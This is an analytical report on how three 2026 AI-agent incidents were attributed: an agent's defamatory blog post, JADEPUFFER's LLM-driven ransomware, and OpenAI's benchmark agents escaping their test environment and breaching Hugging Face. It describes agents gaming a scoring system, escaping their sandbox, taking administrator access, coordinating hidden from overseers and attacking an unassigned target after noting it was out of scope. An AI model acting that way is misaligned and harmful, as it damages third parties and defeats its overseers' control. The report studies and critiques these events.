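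A related dispute, over AI-generated quotations in news coverage of the attack, took only two days to settle. On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. He pointed this out, and the site took the article down that day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, explained that he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* later reported that he had been fired.

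In that case readers could compare the quotations with the blog, and the man quoted could deny having written them. The reporter was named, had an employer and had a reputation to lose. The retraction had no bearing on whether Rathbun had acted alone, but Shambaugh found that some people took it as a sign the whole story was false.

Whether the author was a person or a machine also affects how much harm the article did, which is not true of a data theft. The article's main accusation was that Shambaugh had rejected a contributor because of what it was, which would be a serious charge if the contributor were a person. He told Weiss that some of the damaging parts were technically true but would be bad only if he had rejected a person. He also said he did not consider the article libellous, although he had earlier called it defamatory. The Decoder also described it that way in its headline,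 *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

The harm he did report depended on readers not knowing the context. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its blog rather than his. That figure was his impression, and some of those commenters may simply have liked the code. He told WTOP that a day after the attack, the article appeared on the first page of Google results for his name (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online*, 2026). He had laughed when he read the article, but he went public partly to protect his reputation.

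Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google, and perhaps more after that. Identifying the operator would make someone answerable for the agent, but it would not show what that person had typed. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept parts of the conversation, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model as unknown.

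## JADEPUFFER: a ransomware attack said to need no human, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, had recorded the commands of a destructive ransomware attack and concluded that an LLM was issuing them. But it couldn't see the instructions a person had given the LLM, just as Scott Shambaugh could read everything an AI agent published about him but not what its operator had told it.

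### The claim and the attack

On 1 July, Michael Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, announced in *JADEPUFFER* "what we assess to be the first documented case of agentic ransomware". He defined agentic ransomware as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model", and named the operator JADEPUFFER. The word "documented" limits the claim to the public record, as it does in Anthropic's report, and "operation" excludes PromptLock, which was a laboratory prototype.

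The attack took place in late June, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The intruder got in through Langflow, a free tool for building applications on top of LLMs. Older versions have a flaw that lets anyone run code on the server without logging in, and CISA had listed it in May 2025 as already being used by attackers. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, copied Langflow's own database and looked for other machines it could reach. It then used the Langflow server to attack its real target, a separate production database server also open to the internet.

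There the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, the settings a company's programs need to find and work with one another. It deleted the originals, left a ransom demand in a new table and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 payloads, the commands and short scripts the agent sent. Clark wrote that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated.

The encryption script printed its random key once and, according to Clark, never stored or sent it, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying. Clark may be too certain, because the agent evidently read what its other scripts printed and acted on the results, and he mentions a stolen access key that appeared on the attacker's terminal. If the encryption key came back the same way, the agent's transcript may still contain it.

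Clark did not explain how Sysdig was able to observe the attack. He referred to text "planted" for the intruder to find and to a stolen file written "inside the jail", so the Langflow server may well have been a decoy. The database server seems to have belonged to a real victim, which Sysdig did not name. Sysdig apparently saw that part of the attack only through the commands it captured on the Langflow server. The number 1,342 also appears in the ransom note, which the agent revised two minutes after writing it. The figure comes from the attacker's side, and Clark gave no count from the victim's own records. It is probably right, because the agent had full access to the database and could count the records.

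### Signs that an LLM wrote the commands

Sysdig published far more of its evidence than Anthropic had, including code extracts, timestamps and indicators of compromise, so outsiders can assess most of the signs themselves.

The agent's scripts were full of plain-English comments explaining each step and ranking databases by how much they were worth attacking. Clark argued that people don't annotate throwaway commands like this, while LLMs do it by default. He is right about that, but a person could have had a chatbot write the scripts beforehand, and the comments would look the same. An attacker could also add them to mislead investigators, much as somebody put a fake header in Olympic Destroyer. A remark that one database was the largest is better evidence, because whoever wrote it must have had information about the victim's data. But a person might still have pasted a list of databases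 into a chatbot and run whatever came back.

The most quoted sign is that the agent responded to a failed login with a fix 31 seconds later. It had created an administrator account for itself, but its attempt to log in failed at 19:34:36. Twelve seconds later it tried a default password and also prepared a simpler one of its own. At 19:35:07 it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and created it again by a different method. It logged in 11 seconds later.

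A script with a built-in fallback can do this even faster, but only if its author had foreseen this particular failure. A person passing messages between a chatbot and the server would have needed to complete two rounds in 31 seconds, which is barely possible once and hard to believe over hundreds of payloads.

Clark also claimed that the agent had correctly diagnosed the fault. The evidence for this is weaker, because the successful version changed both the password and the method of encoding it, and the agent may have tried several changes at once without identifying the fault. But it also checked that the encoding software was available, which suggests that it was targeting the right problem.

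The agent also adapted to other replies from the servers. When a storage service answered in a different data format from the one requested, the next script read the new format. When a forged login token failed, the agent stopped trying tokens. When the database would not delete some data because other tables depended on it, the next command dealt with the dependency. These are common problems, and a good script could handle any one of them. A skilled person would have reacted to all of them in much the same way, only more slowly, but Clark's report gives exact times only for the account repair.

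The planted text could be the most persuasive sign. The target showed the intruder some ordinary prose, and in sessions weeks apart the intruder then did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. But readers have little basis for judging this, because Clark published neither the text nor the action, perhaps to keep attackers from recognising the trap. Understanding the prose would rule out a scanner that only matches patterns, but not a human operator.

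These signs are much stronger together than separately. Sysdig very likely saw an LLM connected to a harness, which can both read and keep producing 15 lines of working code in 19 seconds. A fixed script can't read, and a person can't keep writing working code that fast. But the captured commands can't show whether a person was following the session and sometimes typed instructions to the agent, because those instructions would not have gone to the Langflow server.

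Sysdig did not identify the model either. CyberScoop reported that the researchers had found evidence of several models, and mentioned keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark's report lists those keys among the things the agent searched for on the Langflow server, which doesn't show that the attacker used any of those companies' models. Clark wrote that Sysdig could not see the agent's configuration or its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

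### What the person did

Within a week, Clark described a larger human role, telling CyberScoop that a human "still set up and pointed the operation". He said this person had also provided the servers and chosen the victim.

It is less clear who supplied the database password. The agent logged in to the database's most powerful account with credentials that it had not found during the attack, and Clark's report gives their origin as unknown. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in, but did not quote Clark on the point. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* attributed a similar statement to him. A person may well have supplied the password, but the agent could also have guessed it or found it in an earlier session.

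The public evidence divides the work roughly like this:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | A person |
| Setting up the servers | A person |
| Getting the database password | Unknown |
| Breaking into the Langflow server | Probably the agent |
| Searching for passwords and other machines | The agent |
| Encrypting records and deleting databases | The agent |
| Writing the ransom note | The agent |
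| Supplying the Bitcoin address in the note | Unknown |
| Collecting a ransom and restoring the data | No sign that anyone did |

The agent probably carried out the break-in, but this is uncertain because Clark credited it to "this operator" and described the LLM as starting immediately afterwards. CyberScoop's list of what the agent did also begins with the step after the break-in.

Clark still used "end-to-end" in the interview and said that the model's own decisions had driven the attack "rather than a human at the keyboard". That fits his account of the human role if the attack is defined as running from the Langflow server to the ransom note. Many readers would start it earlier, when somebody picked a victim and rented servers, or end it later, with a payment. By that definition, the agent carried out only the middle of the operation. "At the keyboard" is similarly ambiguous, since the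 person who set up the agent presumably used a keyboard too, though not during the attack.

In his original report, Clark mentioned an operator who configured the agent, but he did not list what that person had done, and he called the campaign "fully automated". He was clearer in his follow-up of 20 July, where he summed up the first attack as proof that "a human can point an agent at an environment" and leave the extortion to an LLM.

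The security company Expel had made the same correction on 6 July. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Expel threat intelligence analyst Aaron Walton complained that many second-hand reports "lose sight of the operator". He said Sysdig had named the operator JadePuffer, but people were using the name for the LLM. He worried that they would blame the software instead of its user and fear attacks that chose their own targets. The confusion began in Clark's own report, which first uses JADEPUFFER to mean the operator but later mentions JADEPUFFER's system prompt, which only an agent can have.

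Walton also thought the operator looked like an amateur who had let an LLM encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. Sysdig sells monitoring for the kind of servers the agent attacked and benefits from the story, but it had also published the details Walton based his criticism on.

### Whose Bitcoin address?

Expel and WatchGuard, another security company, appear to contradict each other about whether the ransom note contained a bitcoin address. The summary at the top of Scholes lists "no bitcoin address for extortion" among the operator's mistakes, while WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, an entry in a catalogue of ransomware, gives an address. WatchGuard is right that the note contained one. It took the address from Sysdig's report, which reproduces the code that wrote the note. Walton made a narrower claim than the summary, that the operator hadn't provided "their bitcoin address".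 This may also be true, because the address in the note may not have been the operator's.

According to Clark, the address is the standard example of its type in Bitcoin's developer documentation. It appears so often online that an LLM could easily reproduce it when writing a ransom note. It is also a working address, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. Whoever controls it has moved every deposit out immediately.

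Clark saw two possible explanations. The LLM might have produced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send. Or the operator might have given the agent a real wallet address that happened to match the example. He said Sysdig couldn't tell from its data which was correct.

The second explanation is less likely than Clark made it sound. An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, so there are about 10^48 possibilities, and a new wallet will not match the documentation's example by chance. The operator could control the wallet only if they were, or worked with, whoever already held the example address. A simpler explanation, which Clark did not mention, is that a careless operator copied the example into the agent's instructions as a placeholder and forgot to replace it. The address is therefore weak evidence that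 an LLM was involved. The mistake does suggest that nobody checked the note before the agent left it, which fits Clark's view that the agent worked alone during the attack.

It also makes the extortion look hopeless. A victim who paid would probably have sent the money to a stranger and recovered no data, because the key was apparently lost. The note did include an email address, so a victim who wrote before paying might have received other payment instructions. WatchGuard classed JADEPUFFER as a wiper, malware that destroys data, as well as ransomware. Clark's first claim was about "a complete extortion operation", but an agent that destroys the data without a working way to collect a ransom has arguably not completed one.

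### How the claim spread

The early headlines stayed fairly close to Clark's wording. On 3 July, The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) added "from start to finish, with no human at the keyboard", and Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* also said no human had been at the keyboard.

Three days later, some writers went further. Riley (2026) dropped the keyboard reference from the headline, *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, described an attack that an agent had planned and executed "with no human directing it". That contradicts what Clark told CyberScoop, since somebody had chosen the victim and pointed the agent at it. On 8 July, after the interview, Cawley's headline still described the attack as "run entirely by an LLM". ITPro was more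 careful and noted "a catch" in its headline.

Infosecurity Magazine's coverage became less cautious within two weeks. On 6 July, Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, attributed the claim to Sysdig. Two weeks later, Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, linked to that article and said the operator had been "documented" as the first of its kind. Sysdig had published a second report in the meantime, but nobody else had confirmed its first.

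The claim also entered reference works. *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, stated that the AI had acted "without human intervention". The entry is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views, but readers who see only the OECD's name could easily mistake it for a finding. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed on BleepingComputer's account in *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks*.

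*JadePuffer* (2026), a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had "First Autonomous Agentic Ransomware Campaign" in its title and was open for peer review until 8 August. Its opening was more precise. It attributed the assessment to Sysdig and listed the steps the agent had performed, from reconnaissance to encryption. The list did not include choosing the victim.

WatchGuard went furthest by adding "Agentic" to its types of ransomware and "agentic threat actor", Sysdig's own term, to its types of attacker. It acknowledged that most of what was known about the case came from Sysdig, but wrote in its entry that the agent deployed ransomware "across the network", whereas Clark had described the encryption of one database server. WatchGuard also stated as fact the agent's claim in the ransom note that it had used AES-256 encryption. Clark had warned that this might be an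 overstatement, because the database uses a 128-bit version by default.

### ENCFORGE

On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 file types, including those that hold trained AI models and their training data. He estimated that rebuilding one model for business use would cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

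ENCFORGE did not repeat the two mistakes that Walton had noticed. It protects its encryption key in a way that lets the operator recover it, and its ransom note gives victims an email address for payment instructions instead of a Bitcoin address. The operator may have learned from Sysdig's and Expel's articles, or may have started work on ENCFORGE before either appeared.

That email address was also in the first ransom note, and Clark called it the strongest link between the two attacks. But Sysdig had published it on 1 July, so an imitator could have copied it. The internet address from which the intruder connected is the same in both reports and is arguably a better link. It was also public, but an imitator would have needed control of the machine that used it. The two attacks probably came from the same operator.

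Clark's evidence for an agent was similar to before. When an attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, the intruder wrote scripts to get it running on the underlying machine another way. Clark lists seven versions in less than six minutes, some only 22 seconds apart, each correcting or extending the last. That is again too fast for someone writing by hand. He also treated ENCFORGE's built-in help text as typical of agents, which is much less convincing because most programs of this kind have help text. ENCFORGE was complete before this session began, and Clark's evidence doesn't show whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

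It is also unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything. Clark wrote that the last script started the encryption and counted the locked files, but he did not give the count or describe the loss of any model. He also didn't explain how the scripts could copy a program that had failed to download. Mascellino reported that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass", but Clark had been describing what a single run would do at a company that stored its models together. The Hacker News (2026) wrote only that one run "could encrypt multiple variants". It added that Sysdig had disclosed no further victims, although Clark thought a label in the commands showed that the operator was tracking several targets.

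The second report gave other companies something firmer to check, because Clark published ENCFORGE's hashes. Common threat intelligence tools had recognised neither the packed nor the unpacked version. Another company that found the same file could confirm that the malware was in circulation and perhaps identify a victim, but could not confirm that an agent had delivered it.

On 26 August, Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) more cautiously called the attack "one of the first documented cases" of its kind. Its guests were Clark and his colleague Crystal Morin, so the episode was not independent confirmation. The attack on European schools that Baciu described in November makes it more believable that ransomware criminals use agents, but it was a different operation. Brandefense, another security company, opened *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) by attributing the JADEPUFFER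 claim to "a single vendor report", and kept that description when it updated the article on 18 October.

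## The Hugging Face intrusion: how the attacker was identified, July 2026

Another claim from July 2026 had much better support than Sysdig's. Ten days after Sysdig's first report on JADEPUFFER, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Both companies had kept records, and they identified the attacker by comparing them.

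### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on Thursday 16 July. It described an intrusion into the company's production systems over the previous weekend, "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as keys and access tokens. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists.

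Hugging Face's evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events, which it had analysed with its own AI agents but published none of. It didn't know which LLM had issued the commands or who was running it, and suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a downloadable model that had none. Both suggestions were wrong, but Hugging Face was closer to the truth when it wrote that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a harness for security research.

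Early coverage mostly accepted the claim. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* said the breach appeared to be "one of the first documented cases" of an agent driving a cyberattack, and ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) repeated the story. People argued instead about how Hugging Face had investigated. It had first given the log to leading commercial models, but the work was blocked by safeguards that couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

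Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders needed tools they could use without anyone's permission.

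Forlini's article also contains two incompatible accounts of how the attack began. She wrote that the agent seemed to have acted without a human starting it, but she also quoted Delangue, who believed his company had caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He was assuming an arrangement like JADEPUFFER's, in which a person picks a victim and leaves the agent to work. That was a sensible guess, but nobody could confirm or refute it from Hugging Face's log.

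### Three matches

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Investigators traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Some of the agents had got out of their test environment and reached the internet, but investigators had not yet linked this to Hugging Face.

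The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account at an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI thus learned that it was the attacker. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Simon Willison, who had also written about the Shambaugh case, called this exchange his favourite detail.

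The two matching credentials are the weakest of the three matches, because the agents had picked up many credentials that were already exposed on the internet, where other attackers could have found them too. OpenAI was rightly cautious about them, writing that they made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The storage account is somewhat better evidence, although its login details had also leaked. The server name is the best evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of a machine on OpenAI's research network. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had noticed the name before OpenAI called. If it had, it might have found its attacker a few days earlier.

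On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the attack. It called the incident "unprecedented". In a statement printed with the announcement, Delangue called it "possibly the first of its kind".

### Why two sets of records are better than one

Hugging Face published its post-mortem a week later. Forlini dated it 27 July in one article and 29 July in another, but it was out by 28 July, when Willison (2026) linked to it in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Hugging Face revised it on 29 July, which may explain the later date.

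The post-mortem, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), explained where the log came from. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered records from a machine outside its network that the agents were using as a base. It matched them with records from its own servers and reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. Most victims never get a record like this. But the log contained only commands, and an employee at a rival company or a criminal with a good harness could have been behind them.

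OpenAI could see which model was acting and what it was apparently trying to do, because its transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. But agents can be wrong about whether they have succeeded, as Claude often was in the espionage campaign, and only Hugging Face's records could confirm that the commands had run on its servers.

The two companies' times also agree. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face recorded the last action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later, and put the time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in mid-July, because OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem and by then each company knew what the other had found. But Hugging Face wrote its 16 July disclosure before either company knew that OpenAI was involved,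 so nobody could have adjusted it to fit OpenAI's account.

That matters because some people suspected a publicity stunt. On 23 July, Willison's *The first known runaway AI agent* (2026), whose title went on to ask whether this was "a very bad marketing stunt", linked to a post by Martin Alderson. Four days later, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner "conveniently showcases frontier capability". It advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody independently corroborated it.

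That was good advice about the details, which OpenAI itself had called preliminary. But the break-in already had a second source, and the same article described the two disclosures as coming "from opposite ends". For the whole thing to be a stunt, Hugging Face would have had to report an invented crime to the authorities. Other companies have since confirmed parts of the story. JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its research network, and the cloud company Modal confirmed that the agents had used an application belonging to one of its customers.

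The blog Pixel Envy had refused to take Shambaugh's story at face value in February, but it found Hugging Face's post-mortem persuasive. Its post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* says "A good skeptic follows the evidence" and adds that Hugging Face appears to have provided plenty.

### What the first accounts got wrong

The early accounts contained errors despite agreement on who was responsible. Both companies and the press revised their accounts over the next six weeks.

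| First account | Later account |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July: "tens of thousands" of actions | About 17,600 that it could recover |
| OpenAI, 21 July: a "pre-release model" took part | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Press, 28 July: the agents also got into Modal's systems | They got into an unsecured application run by a Modal customer |
| Hugging Face's post-mortem: one agent | Hundreds of agents |
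| Both companies, July: the agents wanted the test's answers | Most already had an answer and wanted to get it past the scoring software |

Hugging Face couldn't see how many agents had attacked it, and its post-mortem referred throughout to "the agent". Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) counted two, apparently because OpenAI had named two models. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI employees Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton revealed that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI (SC Media, 2026). Each agent was supposed to be working alone on its own task. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate, later counted more than 700 agents that had joined in the attack. The agents shared credentials and a base of operations,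 so they probably looked like a single intruder to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had inferred that the agents broke in to steal solutions, and the files they took supported this. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. But OpenAI described a different motive in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report. It wrote that most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating. They believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

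OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since different agents wrote different things, but anyone who read only the report would get the older explanation. As Rid and Buchanan would have predicted, the companies established how the attack worked long before they understood its purpose. The evidence for the purpose was in the transcripts, which Hugging Face didn't have.

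The announcement of 21 July was also misleading about how OpenAI discovered the attack. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, the company wrote that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team's alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI connected the two only after talking with Hugging Face.

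Nor did the announcement mention any earlier warnings. The Black Hat talk and the August documents did:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and decided that it didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents overloaded a server and it failed. The next day investigators found that somebody had gained administrator access to it.

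OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

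In the company's August technical report, the early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in its August post they "should have".

Hugging Face's first account understated the damage, although the company said it was still investigating. It reported that the breach involved "a limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials". According to OpenAI's report, the agents also ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

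### What OpenAI left out

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained in July about how little OpenAI had published. OpenAI's August report was 37 pages long, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem. It contained no code, and she complained that it lacked the messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. That complaint is a little unfair, since the report quotes one short message from May and the accompanying post quotes several more.

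She also noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt, the instructions it gave the agents at the start of each task. OpenAI didn't answer her question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or change. The prompt is the most important omission, because it would show what the agents had permission to attack and whether anybody had told them where to stop.

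Other gaps are smaller. OpenAI did not name Organization 1. In July it said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, but its August description of the affected third parties covers only two of the four in any detail. It also did not explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June, and said it was still reviewing its response to the warnings.

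### Who set the goal and who chose the target

OpenAI wrote in August that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's staff had still set the agents' goal of solving ExploitGym tasks, which called for hacking. They also removed safeguards and let some agents work on a task for far longer than customers' agents can. At least 198 of the 898 tasks had defeated every model OpenAI had tried, and some may be impossible. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

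The agents made the later decisions. They picked Hugging Face, found credentials, set up places to store what they took and kept going for days. People had chosen the targets in Anthropic's and Sysdig's cases, so this case goes further in that respect. If "end to end" includes choosing a victim and preparing the machines for an attack, the phrase fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than it fits JADEPUFFER, although Hugging Face couldn't have known this when it used the phrase.

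The matching records can't rule out that an OpenAI employee typed "try Hugging Face" into one of the sessions, because Hugging Face's log would have looked the same. The evidence against this is in transcripts from OpenAI, which had good reason to prefer an accident to a crime. But the outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, and nobody has produced any sign of such an instruction. One agent's reasoning, which OpenAI quoted, also suggests there was none: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF [Hugging Face]." If the agent described its prompt accurately, the instructions covered only the assigned target, though the prompt itself would be better evidence.

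In the technical report, OpenAI made its own claim to a first, calling the incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". "Collective" excludes agents that work alone, and "without authorization" presumably excludes criminals' agents, which do what their owners want. But the same report describes an earlier case that also fits that description. In late June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, agents sharing information through a message board exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own server and made themselves its administrators. The July intrusion can be the first only if the June events count as part of it, or if attacks on the company running the agents don't count.

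### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the company's announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written of "a significant security incident".

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had simply cheated. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* also argued that the models were pursuing a goal people had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. The computer scientist Cal Newport agreed that AIs weren't going rogue and thought the interesting lesson was how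 reckless OpenAI had become.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was right if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, but not if it meant a model with malicious goals of its own. He didn't accept that the agent had just done as it was told, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that attempts to present the case as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" missed the point.

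The two camps mostly agree about what happened but understand the word "rogue" differently. To Woodward and Newport, it suggests a machine that has turned on its makers, and there was no sign of that. The others use it to warn of an AI that attacks people nobody told it to attack. An AI can do this without resenting anyone, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers whatever the motive was.

Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI's announcement, and the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published in August, has weakened his argument. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and then, "Yet goal solution." The agent that had distinguished its assigned target from Hugging Face stopped for a while but continued when another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't". METR and Redwood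 also found agents that joined in despite recognising that the attack was out of scope. The description "it was asked to do something, and it did it" leaves out that agents carried out the attack after writing that their instructions might not cover it.

The same reasoning doesn't support the claim that the agents were rebelling either. Most were still trying to pass a test, and the few that had drifted from their own tests were helping other agents with theirs. One of these few described its work as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

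Some critics of the word "rogue" worried that it would excuse OpenAI. Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, told Muncaster (*OpenAI*, 2026) that "the AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails" or decide to carry on after the warnings. His point about the warnings is hard to dispute, since OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that an intruder had taken over one of its own servers. Schneier compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and asked why nobody was prosecuting the company. But calling the agents rogue needn't excuse anyone. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted by Pixel Envy, argued that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even without fully controlling them.

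## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders read some of the transcripts of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Their account is 91 pages long, and many of those pages discuss its weaknesses.

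### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the message board the agents had used, but the copy arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

When OpenAI invited the investigators back in August, they checked the transcripts against the message board. They took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, even though it had picked most of them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

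For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the attack. It handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts, which brought the investigators' total to about 1,300.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
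| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of activity on the message board, 7–13 July |

This random sampling is the best part of the method, because a company can mislead outsiders with unaltered records by choosing which ones to show them. Here the sample exposed a gap, and OpenAI filled most of it. But the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, so the test could not detect anything missing from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. A line-by-line comparison with Hugging Face's own log would have been a stronger check, but for some technical details of the attack, the investigators relied on the two companies' timelines.

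The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had learned the real time. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by nine hours. The order of the main events is probably right, but the estimated time of any one action may be wrong.

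The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. This also meant nobody could rerun it with different instructions to see whether it would still attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

### How many agents, and what they wanted

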